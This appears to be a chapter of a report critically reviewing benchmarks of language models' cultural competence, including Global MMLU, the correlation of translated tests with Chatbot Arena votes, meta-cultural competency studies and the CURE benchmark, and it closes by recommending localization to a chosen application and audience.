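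Developers often test models in other languages by translating MMLU, a widely used set of English exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators examine 2,850 of these questions and found that 28% required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the questions the annotators linked to a particular culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three-quarters of those concerned the United States. A Hindi translation of a question about the United States still tests what the model knows about that country.

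Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the full sample, on the culturally sensitive questions and on the neutral ones. They report that rankings shifted by an average of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the neutral ones. These averages appear to be totals for all 14 models in a language, because the detailed results for 16 languages show that no model moved more than three places in any of them. That would mean a typical model moved about half a place on the sensitive questions and a quarter of a place on the neutral ones.

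Part of that difference comes from the sizes of the two subsets. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive questions make up the other 28% and would produce larger shifts even if they had been chosen at random.

Subject matter may also explain why some models rank lower on sensitive questions. Annotators marked 68% of humanities questions as sensitive, but only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. A small Qwen model had the largest drops on sensitive questions, falling three places in five languages. It may know less about Western culture than the other models, or it may be better at science than at the humanities.

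In the full *Global MMLU* benchmark, models scored higher on average on the culturally sensitive questions than on the neutral ones, but they scored lower in a smaller version with 200 of each. The result evidently depends heavily on the mix of questions. *Global MMLU* is therefore good evidence that a translated exam isn't culturally neutral, but weak evidence about which model serves which culture best.

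To find out whether benchmark scores predict what users think, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared 30 models' rankings on several tests with their rankings on Chatbot Arena. On that website, people ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. These are the results for Chinese:

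| Test | Type | Correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Translated mathematics problems | 0.855 |
| ARC | Translated science questions | 0.818 |
| CMMLU | Questions from Chinese exams | 0.682 |
| Global-MMLU | MMLU with human translation | 0.487 |
| MMLU | MMLU with machine translation | 0.473 |

The paper concludes from the last three rows that local benchmarks match human judgment better than translated ones. But the first two tests are also translations, and both matched human judgment better than the Chinese exams did. ARC and MMLU were even translated with the same software, Google Translate. Translation therefore can't be the main reason for MMLU's low correlation, and what a test asks seems to matter more than where its questions came from.

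The comparison also covers one local benchmark in one language. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.72, which includes the correlation for the Chinese exams. Both tests used the same models, so comparing the two correlations directly would be more precise than this interval suggests, but the result is still tentative.

The votes measure general usefulness more than cultural fit. Wu, Wang and colleagues classified 10,000 requests in each of six languages, taken from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection. Writing tasks made up 30–45% of the requests in every language, and reasoning and programming were also common. A model that is good at mathematics may win votes for its help with code even if it knows little about life in China. A more useful comparison would be between cultural benchmark scores and votes on requests where local customs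 affect the answer.

Users' satisfaction ratings are hard to compare across countries because people in some countries avoid the ends of a rating scale. Asking people in each country to choose between two models avoids this problem, but shows only which model they prefer. A developer who wants to show that a model serves Ethiopians worse than Koreans would do better to count how often people in each country complete the same kind of task with its help.

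### Relations that appear only across many cultures

A person who knows that neighboring countries share many ingredients can make a sensible guess about a cuisine they have never tried. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues that AI systems need this awareness of how cultures relate and vary, and that they must be able to make assumptions explicit and negotiate them with the user. No benchmark could cover every user's background, and customs change. The article also notes that nobody knows whether existing cultural datasets can test these abilities.

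*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests eight models' awareness of cultural variation across 170 countries and nine subjects. The fullest public description is *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The researchers asked a model the same question about all 170 countries and recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer. They then calculated how similar the answers were for each pair of countries.

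Two numbers summarize the result. *Effective rank* is roughly the number of distinct patterns. If four countries all have the same answers it is 1, if they form two matching pairs it is 2, and if no two are alike it is 4. The *spectral gap ratio* measures how much the countries agree overall. Together, the two numbers divide subjects into four types:

| Example | Distinct patterns | Agreement between countries |
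|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High |
| Religion | Few | Low, because countries form separate blocs |
| Food | Many | High, because countries share staples and form clusters |
| Currency | Many | Low |

For a human comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected the answers to vary between countries. This took far less work than collecting gold answers for 170 countries would. Models trained to follow instructions matched the human ranking better than older models, but larger models were not consistently better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched it best, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

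The models' most notable error was to treat each country's dishes as unique to it, like its currency. MBZUAI attributes this error to all eight models, but also reports that GPT-2 treated all countries as alike in every subject, so GPT-2 was presumably an exception. The researchers think the models have learned national dishes as separate labels, without learning the dishes' shared ingredients and regional clusters.

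The human ranking only partly supports this interpretation. People placed convenience foods near the common end, but they placed the national dish near currency, at the country-specific end. Their ranking also measured how much answers vary, not whether countries form clusters. Grouping food separately from currency is reasonable, but it seems to rest more on the researchers' analysis than on the 80 people's answers.

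*The Anthropology of Food* (2026) found that models' internal representations contain clusters, such as food habits that formerly colonized regions share. Models may therefore encode some of this information without using it when they answer a question about a national dish. The study also found that the models failed to capture the worldwide spread of dishes such as pizza and biryani.

The ICML researchers also tested whether their measure predicts how helpful models are in practice. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played users with breakfast habits taken from ten volunteers and asked six models for recipes. Llama models, which had done well on the 170-country test, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Gemma models did worse, despite good scores on tests of facts. Seven of the volunteers then rated some of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them.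 These volunteers ranked the models much as the automated judge had, and also found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

This study is one of the few attempts to connect a cultural score with something a user would want. But the number of models matters more here than the number of conversations, and six models from a few families are too few to establish a general link. Llama could be better at recipes for reasons unrelated to its map of the world. The study was also conducted only in English and tested only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

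A benchmark of one country, however deep, could not have tested whether a model places countries in the right clusters. But this test requires very little knowledge of each country, since a model could place every one correctly while knowing only a few dishes from each.

### "It behaves appropriately here"

Oh and colleagues note that an email to a superior in Korea often begins with a remark about the season or the weather. A model might answer a question about this custom correctly and still write an email that goes straight to the request. Most tests of email writing would miss the problem, because their makers treat the task as culturally neutral. A chatbot's reply in Korean that begins with the equivalent of "Good question!" may also be grammatically correct but sound awkward.

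The same behavior can be considerate in one situation and insulting in another. Zhou and colleagues describe research on Asian American high-school students who imitated a foreign speaker's English. A student might do this to make conversation easier for her immigrant parents, or to mock someone at school. A list of facts about how people talk wouldn't be enough for a model to distinguish the two cases.

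Judgments of what is acceptable differ even between countries that share a language. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed considerably about what counts as hate speech. A test of appropriate behavior therefore needs judges from the place where people will use the model. They also cite research on gender bias in which simple tests did not predict how models behaved in realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories, and results on one realistic task did not predict results on another. If the same is true of cultural tests, a model's results on emails won't predict how well it handles condolences.

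*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) pairs thin and thick versions of four datasets to try to measure more than correct judgments. In both versions, the model reads about a situation and judges whether someone's behavior is acceptable or how to handle it. The thick version also requires the model to explain its reasoning, usually in two to four sentences. Because both versions include context, the comparison isolates the effect of asking for an explanation.

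They tested ten models on 1,000 items from each dataset in both versions, which produced 80,000 responses. GPT-5 graded the explanations on a scale from 0 to 1, using a different standard for each dataset:

| Dataset | What a good explanation had to do | Range of models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd | State every essential part of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm | Refer to the norm of the subgroup, such as an ethnic or religious group | 0.39–0.58 |
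| CASA | Explain what a symbol means in that culture | 0.54–0.79 |
| CultureBank | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin tests systematically overestimate cultural competence, but their results for the judgments themselves are more mixed. The share of correct judgments was usually higher on the thin versions, though not for NormAd. *CURE* also reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer. On SpecNorm, where 65% of the answers are "yes", a model that always said "yes" would be right 65% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.39. Macro-F1 averaged 0.74 on the thick versions and 0.67 on the thin ones, so asking for an explanation seems to have made the models' judgments more balanced.

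The low scores for explanations are better evidence of a weakness, but they can't be compared directly with the share of correct judgments because the standards differ. In NormAd, an explanation fails if it leaves out any essential part of the reference norm. A model that explains most, but not all, of the reason for removing one's shoes at the door may still give good advice.

Scores in the thick versions also varied less. Vo and Koyejo treat this as a sign of stability, though closer scores can also make models harder to tell apart. They also argue that the four kinds of explanation are independent skills, but they measured each skill on a different dataset, so the differences could equally come from the datasets. Applying all four standards to the same responses would separate differences in skill from differences between datasets.

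*CURE* used GPT-5 to grade open answers. Three trained annotators also rated 400 responses, and GPT-5's grades correlated with theirs at between 0.72 and 0.81. Agreement was much closer than in the Igbo test, where an automated grader gave far higher marks than a linguist. GPT-5 was usually given a reference norm to compare with each answer, which makes grading easier. Even so, 78 of the 400 responses (19.5%) led to serious disagreement. Grading was least reliable on distinctions between subgroups, the deepest standard in the benchmark. Serious disagreement arose most often over these distinctions, and the annotators also agreed with one another least on them.

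Agreement with the annotators doesn't show that the reference norms are right. SpecNorm covers 145 countries, and three annotators could have belonged to only a few of the cultures involved. The norms in SpecNorm and CultureBank come from earlier collections that Zhou and colleagues name as examples of mining what people say about culture. An explanation could therefore get a full score for repeating a stereotype in detail.

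*CURE* tests whether a model can give reasons that match a written norm, which is closer to behaving appropriately than answering yes or no is. It doesn't show how people in the situation would react. In a smaller test, 20 Korean office workers, for example, could choose which of two emails they would rather receive from a junior colleague and explain why.

### Choosing the application and audience first

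Zhou and colleagues think that current methods are far from producing systems that are culturally competent in general. They suggest a more limited goal, *localization*, which means adapting a particular application for a particular audience. Companies offered software in many languages long before machine translation was good, because they had to translate only the text in the program, for audiences they had chosen. A team can plan a cultural benchmark in the same order:

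1. **Choose the application.** This limits the depth required. A recipe assistant needs to know about ingredients and meals, but not about funerals.
2. **Name the audience.** This limits the breadth, and can also change how the team divides people. For a health chatbot, how well people understand medical terms may matter more than their nationality.
3. **Decide how the system should behave.** A recipe assistant can suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. A health chatbot may do better to ask about a patient's habits than to assume them from the patient's background.

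Suppose a team is building a recipe assistant for Tamil and Malayalam speakers and has the budget to collect 6,000 answers. It could ask 20 people from each group 150 questions about food. That would give only a rough idea of how customs vary, but the team could recruit both vegetarians and meat-eaters and see where their answers differ. If the team collected the same number of answers across 60 countries, most would be irrelevant to the product.

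The result would support only the conclusion that the assistant gives suitable cooking advice to these two groups. It wouldn't show that the model is accurate about Tamil culture in general, or that it serves Tamil speakers better than Bengali speakers.

Localization is harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose users may ask about anything from anywhere. Its developer could still start with common uses, such as writing, and test emails or invitations for several audiences. But records of past requests come from people who already use chatbots, and Oh and colleagues note that these records mostly reflect the United States and other Western countries. They recommend designing the tasks with the communities concerned, partly to find needs that outside researchers don't know about.

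Naming an audience also means leaving others out. A website that offers "Spanish" rarely lets visitors choose a regional variety, a practical decision that is also a judgment about whose Spanish to support. Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should make such choices openly. Openness doesn't help the people a company leaves out, though, and a company that tests only for its most profitable markets could learn very little about how its model works for everyone else.
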